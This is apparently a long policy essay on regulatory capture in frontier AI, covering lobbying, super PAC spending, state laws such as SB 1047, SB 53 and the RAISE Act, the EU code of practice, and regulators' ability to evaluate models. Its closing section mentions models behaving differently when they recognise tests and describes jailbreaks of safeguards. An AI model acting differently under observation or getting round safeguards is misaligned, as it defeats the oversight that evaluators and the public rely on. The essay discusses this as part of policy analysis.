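A rule that matches a company's wishes is therefore not by itself proof of capture. Carpenter makes this point, and *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) repeats it for AI. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar definition, under which capture requires a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. It calls some industry participation desirable because companies have expertise that officials need.

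In AI, even the first item on Carpenter's list is hard to supply. When Wei and colleagues asked experts what regulation of general-purpose AI should achieve, the answers included 14 different goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 of 17 interviews, but the other goals varied widely and included innovation, legal certainty and community empowerment. People who prioritize innovation will disagree with people who prioritize safety about whether a light rule is a result of capture.

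The distinction is also harder to draw when a company tells the truth selectively. A former congressional staffer described a hearing at which former senior officials who had worked on preventing cybercrime represented a cryptocurrency exchange. They gave Congress useful information mixed with points that suited the company. Carpenter's standard also leaves out bias that nobody in the industry intended, which may occur when an agency writing rules relies on developers because it has no other source of knowledge.

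### Channels of influence

Wei and colleagues held their interviews in January and February 2024. Two were with a current and a former congressional staffer, five with academics and researchers, and ten with people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, four of them in the EU or Britain. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. They showed each expert a table of ways in which an industry can influence policy and asked which were most relevant to AI. These came up most often:

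| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steering which problems and solutions officials discuss, for example by presenting regulation as a way to lose a race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners, briefings and the work of trade associations |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding university research, or supplying the computing power it needs |
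| Information management | 9 | Withholding facts about models and training data, or publicising only favourable ones |
| Status | 7 | Officials' deference to executives and engineers whom they admire |
| Media capture | 7 | Sponsored articles and events held jointly with news organisations |

Four experts named donations and gifts as important. Only one discussed information overload, the tactic at the centre of Wagner's theory.

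Companies can set the agenda by steering debate toward technical detail. The former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to argue about technicalities, and compared this to debating the military over its own statistics, where the other side knows more and can always produce new figures. Civil society groups lose their place in such a discussion because a political question has become an engineering one. But officials need technical detail to write workable rules, so a company that raises it may be helping, obstructing or both.

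The counts show which channels people close to the policy process notice, not how much each channel changed a law. Agenda-setting may also have been mentioned often because the label is broad, covering workshops, slogans and companies' published safety frameworks. With 17 interviews, the difference between nine mentions and seven means little, and the interviewees included no developer employees, who might have disputed the account. Most interviewees did not believe that industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI, though many worried about how much influence it had.

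Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, reached a far more alarming conclusion from news reports. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture in five groups: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest among officials, market power, evasion of the law, and influence over knowledge and public debate. They then searched for these mechanisms in 100 articles. They picked 25 at random from articles they had collected themselves. The other 75 were Reuters stories published around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act.

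Two team members read each article and found 249 instances of capture. The most common groups were influence over debate and evasion of the law. Almost half of the articles, 49, contained an argument that the team regarded as a justification for capture. The most frequent argument was that regulation stifles innovation, in 16 articles, followed by complaints about red tape, in 15.

These figures depend heavily on the researchers' choices. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from their own collection and 3% of the Reuters stories. Working separately, the two readers chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They settled the differences by discussion. The list of mechanisms is also broader than Carpenter's definition. A company that ignores copyright law counts as an instance, although breaking a law is different from influencing the people who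 enforce it. Officials who repeat industry positions and play down others also count, whether or not a company persuaded them.

Birhane and colleagues say that their study does not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it, so their data do not fully support their call for policymakers to treat corporate influence as an emergency. Their firmest findings are specific, such as ten cases of people moving between government and industry in the United States, Britain and France. In four of these, officials held a stake in a company while in office.

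### Do companies flood officials with evidence?

Researchers can test a prediction of Wagner's theory because US agencies publish most of the comments they receive. Tran and colleagues collected 40 AI-related dockets from ten federal agencies. A docket is the file in which an agency gathers comments on a proposed rule or a request for information. After removing very short submissions, duplicates and mass campaigns, they had 2,664 of the 13,698 comments left. They used language models to extract the sources that each comment cited and to help classify them.

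At equal length, comments from universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as comments from businesses. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses, which mainly cited websites.

Commenters of all kinds commonly cited their own work, and over half did so at least once. A group of 38 organisations, 5% of the total, accounted for 55% of these citations. Thirteen were civil society groups, ten were businesses, nine were universities and six were trade associations. Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone allow companies to capture regulators through information.

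Citations are an imperfect measure of technical information, since a developer can describe its own test results without citing anything. The study also excluded supplementary attachments, where a company might put lengthy material. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses, so companies may make part of their case through those associations. Comments are public, while the advocacy that Wei and colleagues heard about takes place at dinners and in private meetings.

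It is also unknown what the comments achieved, because many of the dockets have not led to a regulation. Research on other fields is mixed. Tran and colleagues cite studies by Susan Webb Yackee and co-authors, who found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. They also cite Alexander Love's analysis of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited well-resourced groups but rejected their requests.

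### Safety research as an argument for waiting

Companies can also influence regulation through the technology they build. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) adapts an idea from the legal scholar Tim Wu. Writing about file-sharing networks in 2003, Wu observed that programmers can design software to escape a law's reach, much as accountants design tax shelters. He called such designs mechanisms of avoidance and distinguished them from mechanisms of change, chiefly lobbying, which alter the law itself. Yew and Judge argue that technology can also be a mechanism of change, by shaping rules governments have not yet written.

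One of their examples of avoidance is encryption, which Google and Mastercard used in 2018 to match online advertising data with purchases in shops. Google said that neither side could see the other's personally identifiable information. If encrypted data does not count as personal data, privacy law may not apply, and the companies can still profit from the match.

Yew and Judge focus on evaluations, the tests that measure what a model can do. Companies present evaluations as rigorous enough to support their voluntary promises to add safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of capability, but they also describe the science as immature. In a 2024 letter on SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor later vetoed, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave this immaturity as a reason not to legislate "too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had made a similar point to the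 US government in 2023. Yew and Judge argue that these claims together favour voluntary standards over law.

Government testing can add to the effect. UK AISI often does not publish its results or disclose whether companies acted on them, so its testing may reassure the public without giving outsiders a way to check.

Both of the companies' claims could be true. A test may be good enough to guide a company that can revise it next month, yet too unreliable to justify a fine. Yew and Judge allow for this and do not argue that the techniques fail to protect people. They collect examples, which show that safety research can be used to argue against regulation, but not how often that argument has swayed lawmakers.

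It is hard to tell whether a policy results from regulatory capture. In 2021 Google asked the EU to keep open-source software out of the AI Act, and the final Act exempts most open-source systems. Non-profit groups also wanted an exemption, so the outcome does not prove that Google's request caused it. California's SB 53 is ambiguous too. It builds on safety frameworks that companies had created for themselves, which suggests that they set the agenda, but it also made those frameworks enforceable.

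### Would captured safety rules be too weak or too strict?

People who warn of capture in AI often follow Stigler, arguing that large developers ask for strict rules that small ones cannot afford. Metcalf's article *AI safety and regulatory capture* (*AI & Society*, August 2025) makes this argument at length. Metcalf defines capture as powerful organisations using regulation to enrich themselves unjustly, and sees enormous potential for it in AI safety. A summary on Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, attributes this potential to technical complexity, high stakes and the dominance of a few firms. Captured rules could entrench those firms and create barriers that harm smaller developers and the public. Safety regulation is also popular, with 62% to 79% support in surveys, so a company that asks for it can look responsible even when it expects to gain.

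The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, makes a related argument using the theory of bootleggers and Baptists. In the American South, Baptists campaigned on moral grounds for bans on Sunday alcohol sales, and bootleggers profited from the bans. R Street compares AI safety advocates to the Baptists. The comparison explains how sincere campaigners can help a self-interested company, but it doesn't show whether the danger they warn about is real.

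Metcalf also reviews proposals for preventing capture and, according to Longterm Wiki's summary, finds them insufficient or poorly developed. Wei and colleagues recommend several of the usual ones, including more technical expertise in government, research funding that does not come from industry, and stricter ethics rules. They call their list preliminary, and most of their interviewees doubted that transparency requirements would be enough to curb industry influence. Dickinson argues that companies such as Google and Facebook will shape laws written for particular technologies, and would therefore write few of them and rely on general law against fraud and harm. Italy's orders and California's lawsuit against OpenAI show that general law can reach AI companies. But California sued four months after the Hugging Face hack, and a law that only punishes harm gives regulators no early warning.

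Several facts count against Stigler's fear that incumbents in frontier AI will use regulation to keep out competitors. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed worried about weak regulation or none. Only three discussed using rules against competitors, and one of them, an economist, said regulatory barriers to entry do not matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars. SB 53 puts most of its duties on large developers alone, so the incumbents bear most of the cost. Large parts of the tech industry also fought California's proposed SB 1047, which covered a narrow class of advanced models, as the AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* points out. Companies would have had less reason to resist if they had expected safety rules to protect them.

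Stigler's worry that companies will use regulation to hold back competitors still has some force. One interviewee suggested that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, because rivals would have to spend money to catch up. Lawmakers could also lower SB 53's revenue threshold later, which would extend its stricter requirements to smaller companies. But on present evidence, corrosive capture, in which industry weakens regulation, is the more likely danger for frontier AI.

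Weak rules can themselves do harm. Some of the experts feared that companies would shift legal duties from the developers of general-purpose models to the businesses that deploy them. *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026) uses game theory to study how rules affect these two groups. In its model, a badly designed minimum standard can lower overall safety, because the developer of the base model invests less in safety when the law requires the downstream firm to invest more. The public could then be worse off than with no rule, and if industry pressure produced the bad design, this would be what Carpenter and Moss call strong capture. The model shows only that this harm is possible, not that any existing law has caused it.

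### Capture after the rules are in force

Most of this research concerns how governments write rules, but frontier AI also raises the question of why they seldom use the powers they have. Wei and colleagues' interviewees said little about enforcement, probably because no rules on general-purpose AI were being enforced in early 2024. One expert warned of a precedent elsewhere in the technology industry, where Facebook's platform had allowed racially targeted housing advertisements. The expert said that authorities let some companies break long-standing rules for as much as ten years because enforcers did not understand what was happening and lacked the capacity to apply the old law. The lack of enforcement came to seem more normal with each year that passed.

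In that account, nobody had to pressure the enforcers, so it supports the explanation based on knowledge at least as much as the one based on capture. Other experts expected political influence to grow once rules took effect, because companies would compete to hire the officials who had written them.

Birhane and colleagues point to a more direct sign of political influence. Citing the advocacy group Public Citizen, they report that the Trump administration halted or dropped hundreds of cases of alleged corporate wrongdoing, including scrutiny of Meta's alleged misuse of people's financial data. Capture would lead officials to drop cases they had begun, but so would a president who opposes regulation on principle. The Meta case also concerned advertising rather than frontier models.

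Showing capture in frontier AI enforcement would require evidence that officials prepared a case and then dropped it because a company pressured them. Most of the relevant documents are confidential, and if an authority keeps its investigations secret, outsiders would struggle to notice that it had dropped a case.

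## Have lobbying and election money changed the rules?

Unlike investigators, lawmakers mostly work in public. Drafts are dated, companies publish letters about them, and American law requires lobbyists and campaign groups to report much of their spending. Outsiders can therefore compare what AI companies asked for with what governments enacted. Opponents of strict rules won substantial concessions in California and New York and some in Brussels, but Congress refused their largest request, a ban on state AI laws. The sums spent are poor evidence of whether money produced those results.

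### Lobbying in Washington

Federal lobbyists must disclose what clients pay them and which issues they lobby on. Bloomberg Government, in *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*, counted almost $130 million that lobbying firms earned from AI-related work in 2025. They earned a record $37.2 million in the fourth quarter, 38% more than a year earlier. Microsoft, Meta and Google led the spending.

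The total is too high in some ways and too low in others. Lobbying firms need not split a fee by subject, so a contract that covers both AI and taxes may count in full, and the search terms included self-driving cars and the "internet of things". But the total omits companies' in-house lobbyists. Some of the money came from groups other than AI companies. The Recording Industry Association of America, which wants copyright protection against AI training, paid lobbyists more than $1 million.

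Frontier developers' lobbying spending started small and grew fast. Between the first quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic's rose from $360,000 to $1.56 million and OpenAI's from $560,000 to $1.02 million (Munis, *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress*, 2026). In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic reported spending $2.11 million, OpenAI $1.53 million and the chip maker Nvidia $2.15 million (Infobae, *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington*, 2026). Older technology companies still spend more. Meta spent $5.99 million in the second quarter, about five times as much as OpenAI (Axios, *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights*, 2026).

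The filings list subjects but not the client's position. UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026) reports that OpenAI lobbied in the third quarter on cybersecurity tests for frontier models, safety oversight and antitrust protection for companies that share information. A company could raise any of these to strengthen, weaken or shape a rule. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, thinks the companies are seeking government support for the industry as much as they are resisting rules, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026).

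Some of the growth is a response to government action. Anthropic set a record in the first quarter of 2026, during a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, and spent even more in the second, when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on it. The third-quarter records came after the Hugging Face hack. Infobae reports that the Federal Trade Commission has sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas about safety incidents and privacy, so high spending did not prevent regulatory scrutiny.

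### Two networks with opposite aims

A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, a super PAC launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million personally, which allows OpenAI to say it is staying out of the midterms, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*.

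Public First formed a few months later to oppose it, and favours stricter safeguards. Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action, the network's advocacy group, on condition that none of it goes to influencing elections (Anthropic, 2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own money, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Money for public education can still help a network's campaigns if it frees other donations for them. Each network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans.

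NDTV Profit, carrying a Bloomberg story, gave these totals after the November elections:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates it backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected to Congress | 41, with two races not yet called | 10 |
| Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

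The totals add up to at least $117 million. Stan reports that Molly White, a researcher who tracks technology money in politics, counted $79 million from AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats. Her count covers only congressional races, which probably explains part of the gap. Leading the Future, for example, also spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, the Republican elected governor of Florida.

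Outsiders can't fully trace the money. Leading the Future has sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, so the filings don't show who ultimately did the work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis. The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog, has complained to the Federal Election Commission, which has too few members to act. Leading the Future says its practices are legal. On the other side, Public First Action does not disclose its donors, though Anthropic has announced its own gifts to the group.

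Both networks support some safeguards and overlap on issues such as protecting children online, according to a news article reposted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, so their fight is narrower than one for or against regulation. Developers have also opposed each other in state legislatures. In Illinois, OpenAI backed a bill to shield frontier developers from liability for some catastrophic harms, while Anthropic backed one that would require public safety plans and incident reports, according to Munis.

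### The Bores race

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, was the lead sponsor of the state's RAISE Act, a law on frontier AI. In 2026 he ran in the Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. The district is so safely Democratic that the primary in effect decides who takes the seat.

Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Bores. Its advertisements attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a data company that works with the immigration authorities (Los Angeles Times, *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*, 2026). Groups that favour AI safety rules responded by spending more than $19 million to support him. He lost to Micah Lasher by 39% to 35%, with most of the votes counted.

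Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* gives several reasons to doubt that the industry's money beat him. Lasher had endorsements from the retiring congressman and Governor Kathy Hochul, and at least $10 million from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Traders on the prediction market Kalshi gave Bores a 10% chance when Leading the Future entered the race and 31% the day before the vote. The attacks also brought him national press coverage. The improvement in his odds may have had other causes, but these figures show little sign of the damage that $8 million was meant to do.

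The result did little to change how the seat's representative is likely to vote on AI. Lasher told supporters he would take no cues from either company, and he pledged to pursue the same regulatory agenda as Bores (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*).

The campaign may also have been aimed at other candidates. White told NPR that a major purpose of these super PACs is to send a message to candidates who are deciding where to stand on AI regulation (Michigan Public, *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, 2026). The campaign also cost the super PAC donations. Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI's employees objected, according to NDTV Profit, and the investor Ron Conway, the super PAC's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again.

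### Why win rates say little

Leading the Future's candidates won about 85% of their races and Public First's about 59%. The difference mostly reflects which candidates each network picked. Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, many of whom had little record on AI. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

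In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), White breaks down the success rate of about 92% advertised by Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Small donations to candidates who are certain to win raise the success rate without changing who sits in Congress, although they may still buy goodwill.

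A seat that is safe in November can still have an open primary, where outside money could decide the result, as a Fox News report on three Republican districts pointed out. The two AI networks spent $50.7 million in primaries, mostly where the outcome was in doubt, but $21.3 million of that went to Bores's race alone.

Losses are just as hard to interpret. Leading the Future's largest bet in a competitive general election was on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. She lost, although two super PACs linked to the network spent $4.8 million on her. Voters in Texas and elsewhere also turned against Republicans that night, so AI money may have had little to do with her loss.

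Winning with a funder's money also does not commit a candidate to the funder's views. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of Leading the Future's top beneficiaries, called for federal safeguards on AI. Donalds supported state AI rules that the network's donors oppose. Voters often heard nothing about AI in the campaign ads. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, studied more than 300 online advertising campaigns. Arms of Leading the Future ran one that praised McAdams for having "fought back against MAGA", Donald Trump's movement, and another that promoted a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior".

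### SB 1047 and the 2024 veto

The legislative record is better evidence than election results. In February 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the first state bill to regulate advanced models. It covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million to train. The version the legislature passed barred developers from releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of causing mass casualties or comparable damage. It also required that developers be able to shut a model down and that, from 2026, they hire an outside auditor every year.

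Industry pressure changed the bill before it reached the governor. Anthropic asked for amendments in July 2024. In August lawmakers dropped a proposed state agency for frontier models, removed criminal penalties for false statements, and limited the Attorney General's power to seek penalties before any harm happened. Several of these changes matched Anthropic's requests, and the company then gave the bill qualified support. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm of the two Leading the Future donors, still opposed it.

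Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, as its opponents had wanted, but accounts of the reason differ. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) attributes the veto to objections from the technology industry. Rogelberg cites concerns that the bill would stifle innovation and was too broad. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings, and could give the public a false sense of security.

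That objection can't be the whole explanation, because a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also selects developers by computing power and adds a revenue test. The bigger difference is that SB 53 has no release ban, shutdown requirement or mandatory audit. Companies had fought those obligations, but so had people with other motives. Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress opposed SB 1047, and some academics feared that it would harm open-source development. Even without donations or lobbying, a governor who wanted to keep a large industry in his state would have had reason to veto the bill.

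### What SB 53 left out

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice on frontier AI. The group published its report in June 2025, and Wiener then rewrote SB 53 as a broader transparency bill. That summer's version required large developers to hire independent auditors from 2030, but lawmakers removed the requirement in September. Anthropic endorsed the bill the same month. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto.

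Companies had long argued that compulsory audits were too burdensome. The experts' report does not account for lawmakers' decision to drop them, because it treated outside assessment as a valuable part of AI policy. Wiener may have needed to drop the audits to get Newsom's signature. In February 2026 Wiener predicted that audit provisions could return under the state's next governor, Broadband Breakfast reported. This suggests that he saw Newsom as an obstacle, but it is unclear whether Newsom was acting on the companies' wishes or his own judgement. California returned to the subject in 2026 with laws on outside auditors.

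In August 2025 OpenAI also urged Newsom to treat a company as compliant with state rules if it had accepted federal testing or signed the EU's code of practice. Lawmakers granted a small part of this. State officials may let developers meet the incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal standard, but the other duties remain.

The companies therefore prevented an audit requirement without preventing the law.

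### New York's RAISE Act

The version of the RAISE Act that the New York legislature passed in June 2025 required safety plans and reports of serious incidents, and it prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

The bill then waited six months for Governor Hochul's signature while the industry campaigned against it. In November, Leading the Future announced a multimillion-dollar effort to defeat Bores (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025, *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The network called the bill part of a "patchwork" of state laws that would slow American progress and help China. An affiliated group, Build American AI, announced a $10 million advertising campaign for a federal law that would override state ones.

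Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislative leaders agreed to amend it. New York governors often sign a bill as passed on the understanding that the legislature will adopt negotiated changes in the next session. The changes cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, removed the ban on releasing dangerous models, and brought most of the text close to California's SB 53. But developers must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and New York created an office to oversee developers.

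Industry opponents of state regulation did not get a veto, but the amended law is far weaker than the one the legislature passed. The election campaign overlapped with the decision, which makes influence more plausible here than for SB 1047. Hochul explained the changes by saying that New York and California should share a common standard, which would make compliance easier for companies operating in both. About a week earlier, President Trump had also signed an order against burdensome state AI laws, which gave New York a reason to stay close to a law already in force. No public evidence shows how much the campaign mattered compared with these other reasons.

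### The attempt to override the states

Federal preemption of state laws was the clearest shared goal of the companies that wanted lighter regulation. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision, which Republican governors, state attorneys general and child safety groups had opposed. That autumn supporters tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill, but congressional leaders left it out.

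Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 directing the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws and to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. An executive order cannot by itself repeal a state law, and SB 53 took effect three weeks later as planned.

Donations may have bought access to the White House. Bloomberg Government reports that Greg and Anna Brockman gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump, and that Marc Andreessen advises the president. But before he took office, Trump had promised to remove AI rules, so donors did not need to persuade him, and they may have backed him because he already agreed with them.

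Congress took up the matter again in 2026. In March the White House published a framework for a law to override state rules, and Build American AI urged lawmakers to adopt it, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker*. The same month Marsha Blackburn, the Republican senator who had led the removal of the ten-year ban, released a discussion draft that combined preemption with new federal duties for AI developers. By July the companies' attempts to persuade Congress had been unsuccessful, according to Fakti's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times report.

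Blackburn's draft shows that preemption could either weaken or strengthen regulation. Congress could override SB 53 and leave nothing in its place, or replace it with stronger duties in all fifty states. Wiener himself has proposed SB 53 as a national standard.

### The EU's code of practice

Independent experts drafted the AI Act's code of practice on general-purpose models for the European Commission between autumn 2024 and July 2025, with comments from nearly 1,000 participants. Meta and Google complained early in 2025 that the drafts went beyond the Act. The US government also lobbied against the code.

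Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, reported that model providers had privileged access to the drafting process, including their own workshops with the drafters, while civil society groups had far less access. The third draft made one change that fits their complaint, moving large-scale discrimination from the list of systemic risks that every provider must assess to a list of risks to consider. But the drafters could have made this change without pressure, because discrimination usually comes from how people use a model, and other parts of the Act deal with uses.

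The final code kept important duties that cost the companies money. Providers of the most capable models must usually bring in independent outside evaluators, a requirement that California had considered and dropped. Meta, one of the industry's largest companies, refused to sign, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft did. The companies' regular access to the drafters may have softened the text, but Meta would probably have signed a code written mainly to suit the industry.

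### The Digital Omnibus

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the AI Act for two years. They wanted the pause to cover both general-purpose models and high-risk systems, the Act's term for AI in sensitive uses such as hiring, credit and medical devices. The Commission publicly refused, but in November it proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, that would delay the rules for high-risk systems.

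The amendments came into force in late July 2026, days before most of the high-risk duties were due to apply. They delayed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for systems in sensitive uses, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Industry got most of the delay it wanted for these systems but none for general-purpose models, where providers' duties and the AI Office's power to enforce them began on schedule.

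Lobbying was one of several pressures behind the delay. European standards bodies were late with the technical standards that companies needed to comply, and some national governments had not yet named the authorities that would enforce the rules. European leaders also worried about falling behind the United States economically, and the Trump administration was attacking EU technology rules. The delay cannot explain why regulators seldom intervene in frontier AI, because it did not apply to the rules on frontier models.

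### What the money can explain

The industry did best in the United States when a single executive controlled the last step. Newsom could veto SB 1047, Hochul could demand changes to the RAISE Act, and Trump could issue an order without Congress. Only one senator supported preemption in a recorded vote. Five or six cases are too few to establish a rule, but a plausible reason for the pattern is that executives can negotiate in private and worry about jobs and tax revenue, while senators have to defend a public vote to constituents.

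Most of the election money came too late to affect these decisions. Leading the Future did not exist when Newsom vetoed SB 1047, when the drafters finished the EU code or when the Senate rejected the ten-year ban. Of the laws considered here, only the RAISE Act changed while the network was campaigning against its author. The lobbying totals cover Washington, where Congress has enacted no frontier AI law, but exclude lobbying in California, New York and Brussels, where the rules were written. Nobody can use these data to link a specific amount of spending to a specific amendment.

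Industry opposition probably weakened SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, since the provisions dropped from them were ones that companies had fought. There is much less evidence that money caused this. Companies also had arguments that some independent experts shared, technical knowledge that lawmakers lacked, and the ability to move jobs elsewhere. Money may have helped them get lawmakers to listen.

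This record cannot show whether the money discouraged legislators from proposing bills. Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants tougher AI rules, told the Los Angeles Times that members of both parties feared a repeat of 2024, when Fairshake spent $40 million to help defeat Senator Sherrod Brown. That fear may have faded after Brown won a Senate seat in 2026, although the cryptocurrency industry spent $64 million against him. Two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll thought AI would do society more harm than good. The incoming House includes Wiener and Manny Rutinel, an author of Colorado's AI law, both of whom Public First supported.

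Opponents of regulation need much less influence than its supporters do. A federal bill must pass both chambers and escape a veto. AI regulation also needs 60 votes in the Senate, as Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election, so 41 senators can stop it.

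## Do regulators have the knowledge and people to judge a frontier model?

A regulator may fail to act even if nobody has lobbied it. An official who cannot tell a dangerous model from a safe one has some reason to leave both alone, because a needless restriction also does harm. Frontier models are hard to judge, and the public bodies that oversee them are far smaller than the companies that build them.

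### What a regulator has to find out

Before delaying or restricting a model, a regulator would want to know what it can do, whether its safeguards hold, and what the developer does with it before release. The developer controls most of the evidence on all three.

Researchers often measure a dangerous capability by comparing people who have the model with people who don't. In an example from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, novices simulate a core sequence of steps in a biological attack, some with access to the model and some without. The difference between the two groups' success rates measures how much the model helps. If 10% succeeded without the model and 25% succeeded with it, the model would have added 15 percentage points. Such a trial takes volunteers and time, and the result applies to one version of one model.

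Standard sets of test tasks, called benchmarks, are quicker to run but go out of date. Most saturate within years or even months, meaning that the best models score so high that the test no longer separates them (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*). On one benchmark for reproducing research results, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and saturated the test fifteen months later, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours. That is near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure, so a regulator could not tell from the result how far above 16 hours the true figure was.

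Agents, which plan and carry out many steps by themselves, take more work to judge than chatbots. In Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies how to evaluate agents, gave the simple example of booking a flight. Older tests checked only whether the agent had booked the right one. An agent can make a serious mistake along the way and still pass that check, so evaluators have to look at every step, and they have no standard process for doing so. The Hugging Face attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions, which one person would need about seven working weeks to read at a minute each. Evaluators can have other AI models read the logs, but then they have to judge those models too.

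A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic automatically scores its models for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that goes against what the developer or user intended, and lower scores are better. Haiku 5.5, the smallest of four recent models, scored 3.19, and Fable 5.2, the largest, scored 2.67. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, cautioned that the models' growing awareness of being tested complicates the picture, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report. An official who sees a lower score cannot tell how much of the difference comes from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of tests.

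Safeguards are the refusals, filters and monitoring that stop people from using a model's dangerous abilities. A jailbreak is a way around them. Some jailbreaks work only for a particular request, while a universal one unlocks a wide range of forbidden help. In a June 2026 statement quoted in thezvi's *American Government Takes Down Claude Fable*, Anthropic said that its own teams, the US government, UK AISI and private testers had together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards of its Fable 5 model without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic still expected that someone eventually would, and doubted that any company could make its safeguards perfectly resistant to jailbreaks.

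A test that finds no jailbreak can still leave substantial risk. Suppose testers spend 3,000 hours and find no universal jailbreak. By a standard statistical rule, the highest success rate consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, is about one per 1,000 hours. At that rate, attackers around the world who put in 100,000 hours could succeed as many as 100 times. This calculation assumes that every hour of work is equally skilled, which is a simplification. But even a regulator with excellent testers would have to decide how much remaining risk to accept, which is not a technical question.

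A company's own use of its model is the hardest part for regulators to see. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development, up from none in February, and that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering there, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*. No benchmark of a released model would have revealed these numbers. The company argued that everyone should minimise the gap between what the leading laboratories and the public know, and it urged other developers to publish comparable figures.

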